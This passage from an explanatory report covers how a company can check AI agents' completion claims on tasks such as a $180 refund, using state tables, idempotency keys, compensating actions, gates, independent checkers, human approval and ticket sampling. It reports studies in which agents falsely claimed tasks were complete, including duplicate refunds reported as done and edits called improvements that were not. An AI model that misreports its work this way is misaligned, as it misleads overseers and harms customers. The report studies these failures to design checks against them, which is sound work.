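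3. If the records match, the ticket moves to "awaiting confirmation". The customer reads that the company has sent $180, and by which date it should arrive.
4. Steps that the company can't easily reverse, such as the letter to the hotel, wait.
5. The ticket closes when the customer confirms or the bank reports that the money arrived. If neither happens, a timer closes it a few days after the due date, once the program has read the records again.
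6. If the customer or an employee objects, the ticket reopens with its full history, its last owner and a list of the downstream steps that have already run.

The timer starts on the date the money is due. In the support platforms' version of this case, every timer expired before the customer had any reason to complain. Drupal's "Fixed" stage also gives people two weeks to object, but it starts when the developer changes the status, even if no one can test the fix yet.

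| State | Meaning | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent or an employee is handling the request | To *claimed*, with evidence; to *with a person*, if the agent gives up or runs out of turns |
| Claimed | The agent has submitted evidence, and no downstream step may start | To *awaiting confirmation*, if the records match; back to *working*, if they contradict the claim; to *with a person*, after the third contradiction; to *outcome unknown*, if the check fails, times out or finds the payment pending |
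| Outcome unknown | Nobody can tell yet whether the refund went through, and nobody may issue a new one | To *awaiting confirmation* or *working*, once a later check gives an answer; to *with a person*, after two hours |
| With a person | A named employee owns the ticket and has a deadline | To *working* or *awaiting confirmation*; to a second employee, if the deadline passes |
| Awaiting confirmation | The records show one correct refund | To *closed, confirmed*; to *closed, no reply*, after the timer and a second check; to *with a person*, if anyone objects or the second check fails |
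| Closed, confirmed or no reply | Nobody is working on the ticket | To *with a person*, if the need proves unmet |

The agent can change a ticket's status only from "working", and it can't close the ticket. Having two closed states also keeps the company's statistics accurate, because a customer's silence never counts as confirmation.

A check that gets no answer needs different treatment from one that finds no refund. If the payment service is down, sending the ticket back to the agent could lead it to issue a second refund. The program can safely repeat the check every few minutes, because looking up a record changes nothing. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a similar state for uncertain outcomes and notes that holding an item there indefinitely delays the work without making it unsafe. The delay still harms the customer, so a person has to take over eventually. *Evidence-Guided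 Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this person may not answer before the business deadline. The table therefore lists a second employee, as escalation rules for on-call engineers do.

For a password reset, the company might reasonably choose the opposite default. If the check is down, the ticket could go through with an "unchecked" label, since the customer will find out within a minute whether she can log in.

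### When a retry pays the customer twice

A payment request can time out after the payment service has received it. The refund may then have failed, gone through, or still be on its way. An obvious remedy is to look for the refund and repeat the request only if it is missing, but this can go wrong:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests the $180 refund |
| 10:00:30 | The request times out |
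| 10:00:40 | The agent looks up the refunds for the booking and finds none |
| 10:00:45 | The agent repeats the request, and the service pays $180 |
| 10:01:30 | The first request takes effect, and the service pays another $180 |

The lookup at 10:00:40 was accurate. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that looking up the record can't reliably prevent a double payment unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. An agent that always completes the refund when the first request is lost must at some point send a second one. If the first request is instead delayed until after that point, the agent has the same information when it decides, so it still sends the second request and the customer is paid twice.

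If the service guaranteed that a request takes effect within two minutes or never, the agent could wait two minutes and then check whether it had, but few services publish such a limit. The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. A service that supports keys carries out the request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Anyone who has the key can therefore use it to retry safely, even while the first request is still on its way.

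Li tested both remedies on Limbo, a set of six simulated services, with nine models and 25,930 runs. When the write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the write in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. The same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

Offering a key on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys without any further change, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. *RetryBench* (2026) also reports no duplicates among the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still on its way.

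The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so the program in step 2 counts the refunds instead of only checking that one exists.

Keys prevent duplicate writes only if the receiving service recognises them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 workflows in which the write succeeded but the reply was dropped. Plain retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching keys lowered that only to 45%, because three of the 12 services recognised them. Duplicates disappeared for those three. The study used two small open models, so the 53% rate is weak evidence about current ones, but whether a service recognises keys does not depend on the model.

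The travel company's program should create the key when the company approves a refund and store it before the first attempt, so that any agent or employee who retries uses the same key. Keys can expire, as Zhu and colleagues note, so a retry the next day may no longer be safe, and a person should have the ticket by then.

### Undoing steps that have already run

Even a careful handoff will sometimes let a false claim through, and the company then has to undo whatever followed. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to organise the undoing, which they called a *saga*. A saga, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) summarises it, splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the completed steps, usually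 in reverse order.

In the refund example, a saga might look like this:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the booking as settled in the accounts | Mark it as unsettled | Any report that went out in between |
| Write to the hotel to recover the money | Send a second letter that withdraws the claim | The hotel has read the first one |
| Tell the customer that her money has arrived | Send a correction | She may already have spent it |

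Each compensating action is a new action that needs its own permission and can fail or time out. Zhu and colleagues also block the reversal of a step while another step that depends on it is pending or still in effect. For instance, if the company reversed the accounts entry while the hotel letter was on its way, it would be demanding money for a refund that its books no longer showed.

A compensating action may leave some of the harm in place. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even when the agent later refunds one of the charges, because the customer was still charged twice. This is a good reason to finish with the steps that would leave the worst harm after compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit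 authorisation for the last group.

Some systems ask a language model to work out the compensating actions. SagaLLM, an agent system built on sagas, generates them when it constructs the workflow, according to *POLAR* (2026). *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that the model may choose the wrong operation or the wrong inputs. Employees can remove that risk for a refund process with three downstream steps by writing the compensating actions by hand, but this is much harder when an agent improvises its steps.

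The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Gates that strand work

A *gate* is a rule for deciding whether a completion claim may trigger the next step, such as the refund check. Wang and colleagues compared gates based on the model's own report with gates based on the state of the system. Their results show how a gate can fail even when it never passes a false claim.

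The first test replayed 336 recorded runs under two rules. Under the first rule, a run ended when the model tagged its message "completed" or when a required tag was missing. Under the second rule, a program worked out the stage of the task from the simulated environment and ignored the tags.

| | Gate reads the model's tag | Gate reads the state of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correctly | 114 | 164 |
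| Dead end because a tag was missing | 62 | 0 |
| Stopped too early on a false "completed" | 8 | 0 |
| Task never finished | 152 | 172 |

The zeros follow from the design, since a program that reads no tags can't fail because of one. Of the 70 runs that the first gate cut short, 50 went on to finish the task. The first gate ended nearly eight times as many runs for a missing tag as for a false claim. The second gate didn't help the other 172 runs, in which the agent never completed the work.

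Wang and colleagues then ran the gates live in the same simulation they had used to compare the no-tool-call rule with text markers. The simulation had 12 two-step scenarios, and they ran each arrangement 576 times.

| What decides whether the run continues | Tasks completed | Ended on a missing tag | Stopped on a false "completed" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
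| Whether the reply contains a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| System state, first wording | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| System state, second wording | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

When the model stopped before the task was done, the gate that reads the system's state sent it a message telling it to continue. With the first wording of this message, the completion rate was 40.8%. The second wording also authorised the model to use default values, as the simulated user's message did in the first two arrangements, and this permission roughly doubled the rate to 81.1%.

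The comparison between 81.1% and 53.8% doesn't isolate the effect of the gate either, because the set-ups also differed in who told the model to continue and how. Wang and colleagues treat it as a comparison of whole set-ups and do not claim that one architecture is always better.

The average also combines very different results from individual models. Qwen3.5-35B completed 2 of its 72 tasks when the gate required a tag and 51 when it did not. Qwen3.5-122B did better with the tag, completing 50 tasks compared with 32 without it. Two of the eight models accounted for 110 of the 131 dead ends. A company that changes its model may therefore need to retest its gate.

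Zhu and colleagues found a similar drawback to caution in simulated workflows with timeouts and half-finished steps. A program blocked every action that could cause a violation in any situation consistent with the evidence. Two locally run models worked through 58 cases with this protection, and none of their actions introduced a new violation. But when the models had only the evidence, they reached a provably safe completion in 9 cases. When a planning program suggested the next action, they did so in 30. The other 28 stayed unresolved, although some of them may have had no safe solution. The planner had a list of every way the services might behave, which a real company wouldn't have.

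The lesson for the refund ticket is to design the rejection message as carefully as the check. The message should include what is missing and what the agent may do about it, as in "The payment service shows no refund for this booking; you may submit one with the stored key." If it reads only "Claim rejected," the agent has to guess. Some tickets will still be rejected repeatedly, so the state table sends a ticket to a person after its third rejection.

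### Checks that read the result instead of the agent's account

The refund check works because it was written specifically for refunds. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests a general version on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. When the agent says it has finished, a separate model receives the original instruction and access to the computer, and looks for the requested result. This checker can't edit files or see the agent's plan or messages. If it rejects the work, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix the gap the checker identified.

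In one case, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. A copy in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar held only eight, and the check detected the shortfall.

The check missed most other faults. The agent submitted 105 tasks, of which 76 fell short of a perfect score. The check passed 68 of those 76 and rejected eight. It also wrongly rejected one of the 29 perfect results. These counts cover only final verdicts, so they leave out some of the check's benefit. It sent back 28 tasks at least once, and six of those ended in full success. Without the check, full success fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

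Yang and colleagues explain that the check reliably finds missing files, unsaved changes and results in the wrong place. It rarely finds a wrong value, because a model that reads the same source and interprets it the same way tends to reach the same wrong answer. The refund check avoids this problem because the company already knows the right amount is $180.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much the source of the evidence matters when an agent works in a long loop. Their agent repeatedly edited the sign-up page of a web app to attract more sign-ups, and one of three gates determined whether each edit was kept. The first relied on the agent's own verdict. The second used a stronger model that read the files and the changes and was told to reject by default. The third counted sign-ups from simulated visitors, which the agent could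 not reach or alter. Each gate was tested in three runs of six edits, and every run started from about 33 sign-ups.

| Gate | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Best version reached | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 56% | 95 sign-ups | 77 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The agent called its edit an improvement all 54 times. Under the first gate, it made the big improvements early and then gradually undid them, because later edits that sounded just as sensible drove visitors away. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements.

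The third gate's 0% is true by definition, because that gate accepted only edits that raised the count. A second task gives a more useful comparison. Success there meant meeting five requirements that anyone could verify in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps, and the stronger model made no wrong acceptances. The same kind of judge had failed when the evidence was not in the material it was judging.

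This is a small pilot with one agent, and Park and Choi wrote the simulation that determined which edits attract visitors. They claim only that the gap exists, and expect its size to change with the simulation. They also describe a case where the sign-up count was arguably the worse guide. The agent removed the email verification step, and the stronger model rejected the edit because it added unverified users. Sign-ups had risen, so by that count the model had rejected a real improvement, and a gate tied to the count would have accepted the edit. An external check covers only what it measures. The refund check, for example, would pass a correct $180 refund to a customer who had asked for a new booking.

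### When a check pays

Checks cost money, and most completion claims on easy work are true. A check is worth running if:

p × d × L > v

Here *p* is the share of completion claims that are false, *d* is the share of those that the check catches, and *L* is the average loss from one false closure that an early catch would prevent. The cost per claim, *v*, includes false alarms. If the check costs *c* to run, wrongly stops a share *f* of true claims, and each wrong stop costs *h* to sort out, then:

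v = c + (1 − p) × f × h

Two examples are a password reset and a cancelled flight. Advani's airline figure gives a *p* of 11% for the flight. That data includes no password resets, but the telecom rate of 0.4% may be a fair substitute, since in both cases the customer can test the result at once. Yang and colleagues' one false alarm in 29 gives an *f* of 3.4%. The other figures are assumptions. A lookup costs one cent and catches 90% of false claims, and each false alarm takes $4 of an employee's time. A failed reset costs the company $5 when the customer writes again. A passenger who wrongly believes that her flight is cancelled and refunded loses a $400 fare.

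| | Password reset | Cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| False share of claims (p) | 0.4% | 11% |
| Share caught (d) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss per false closure (L) | $5 | $400 |
| Expected saving per claim (p × d × L) | $0.02 | $39.60 |
| Cost per claim (v) | $0.15 | $0.13 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

For the flight, the answer hardly depends on the assumptions. Even a check that caught a tenth of the false claims, as Yang and colleagues' check did, would save more than $4 per claim.

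Whether to check the password reset is a closer call than it looks. Nearly all of the check's cost comes from false alarms, so a check that raised fewer of them could cost much less. The current check would also be worth its cost if more than about 3% of the agent's claims were false. The $5 loss from a false claim assumes that the customer forgot her password. If she asked for the reset because someone had broken into her account, a false "done" would leave the intruder with access, and the loss could be thousands of dollars.

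A company can also get the wrong answer by leaving the customer's losses out of *L*. If the passenger never complains, the airline keeps her $400 and the false closure looks profitable.

### Asking a person to approve

A person can notice things that no record contains, such as that the customer wanted a new booking and never asked for a refund. People also catch many errors that agents leave behind. In Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, most visible repairs came after a developer objected. It is sensible to ask a person before taking a step that nobody can undo, such as a large payment to a new account.

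Human approval is difficult because the reviewer has to stay attentive when few of the claims she sees are false. Suppose an employee approves flight cancellations after a database check has removed 90% of the false claims, and each review costs $4. Only about 1.2% of the claims that reach her are false, or roughly one for every 80 true ones. With a $400 loss for each false claim she misses, her review pays only if she catches more than about 82% of the false claims that remain, all of which got past the database check. Without that check, 11% of the claims would be false, and she would need to catch only 9% of them.

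After dozens of correct claims in a row, she has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. This tendency to trust a machine because it is usually right is called *automation bias*. There is little evidence of how strongly it affects people who approve agents' claims. Jason Lemkin believed Replit's agent when it said that his data was gone, but he is one person, and he tried the rollback anyway. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers can keep watching closely for long, but they did not measure this.

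Tests of handoffs tend to assume that the person receiving the handoff will check what actually happened. Li's agents could ask a simulated operator, who inspected the true state of every failed write and answered after 15 simulated minutes. In one version, the operator never answered. A real employee might read only the agent's summary and answer in ten seconds.

A company can measure its own approvers by adding known false claims, tied to dummy bookings, to their queue. If an employee approves 12 out of 20, her *d* is about 40%, and the company knows that the approval step is weaker than it appears. One of Advani's model judges did better without the agent's closing message, so it might help to show approvers the customer's request and the payment record before the agent's account. It is not known whether this works on people.

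Approval probably helps most where it is rarely required. Someone who reviews five large refunds a day can open each booking, but with 500 small ones she will mostly approve them without checking.

### Sampling closed tickets

To apply the cost rule, a company needs values for *p* and *d*, and it can estimate both by rechecking a random sample of its closed tickets. An employee looks up each ticket in the payment records and, where possible, asks the customer, ideally before reading the agent's closing message.

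Suppose the company closes 4,000 tickets in a month and checks 200 of them at random. If six are false closures, the estimate is 3%, or 120 tickets. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%, or about 55 to 255 tickets. If the sample contains no false closures, up to 1.5% of the month's closures could still be false.

Since some false closures cost far more than others, the company may want to look harder at expensive tickets. It then has to weight the results. Suppose 3,600 of the tickets are simple requests and 400 are large refunds, and the employee checks 100 of each. She finds one false closure among the simple requests and eight among the refunds. Adding these up gives nine out of 200, or 4.5%, which is far too high for the month as a whole. The correct estimate is:

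(1% × 3,600) + (8% × 400) = 36 + 32 = 68 tickets, or 1.7%

The same sample can also be used to estimate how well the gate works. If the gate stopped 300 false claims that month and an estimated 68 got through, it caught about 300 of 368, so *d* is roughly 82%.

Sampling has to include the tickets that closed because nobody replied, where false closures are probably most common. As with security alerts, sampling works badly for errors that are very rare and very harmful.

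### Advice, research and other work without a record

Checking a database can't show whether some kinds of work were done well. Suppose the travel company asks an agent which of three hotel chains to drop, and the agent delivers a memo. A program can confirm that the file exists, but not that the recommendation is right.

The closest substitute is to write down, before the agent starts, what the memo must contain. The memo must cover all three chains, use two years of complaints, and give a source for every figure. Park and Choi's second task suggests that a model can judge such requirements fairly well when they are explicit and the evidence is in the document. But a memo could meet all of them and still be wrong, so someone also has to test the content.

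That person need not repeat the whole job. She could check whether ten of the memo's 40 sources support the figures next to them, and send the memo back if two do not. She could also work out one hotel chain's complaint rate from the company's own tickets, without looking at the agent's method. A different starting point matters because Yang and colleagues' check repeated the agent's errors when it interpreted the same source in the same way.

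The agent should also state what it left out, as Claude Opus 5 did in one of its file reviews, so that the manager can decide whether the gap matters.

Closed-loop follow-up, which hospitals use for referrals, can provide an answer later. If the company drops a chain, it can compare complaints six months later with those from before. Until then, "delivered" is a more accurate status for the memo than "resolved", because the agent has handed over a document and the decision is still the manager's.
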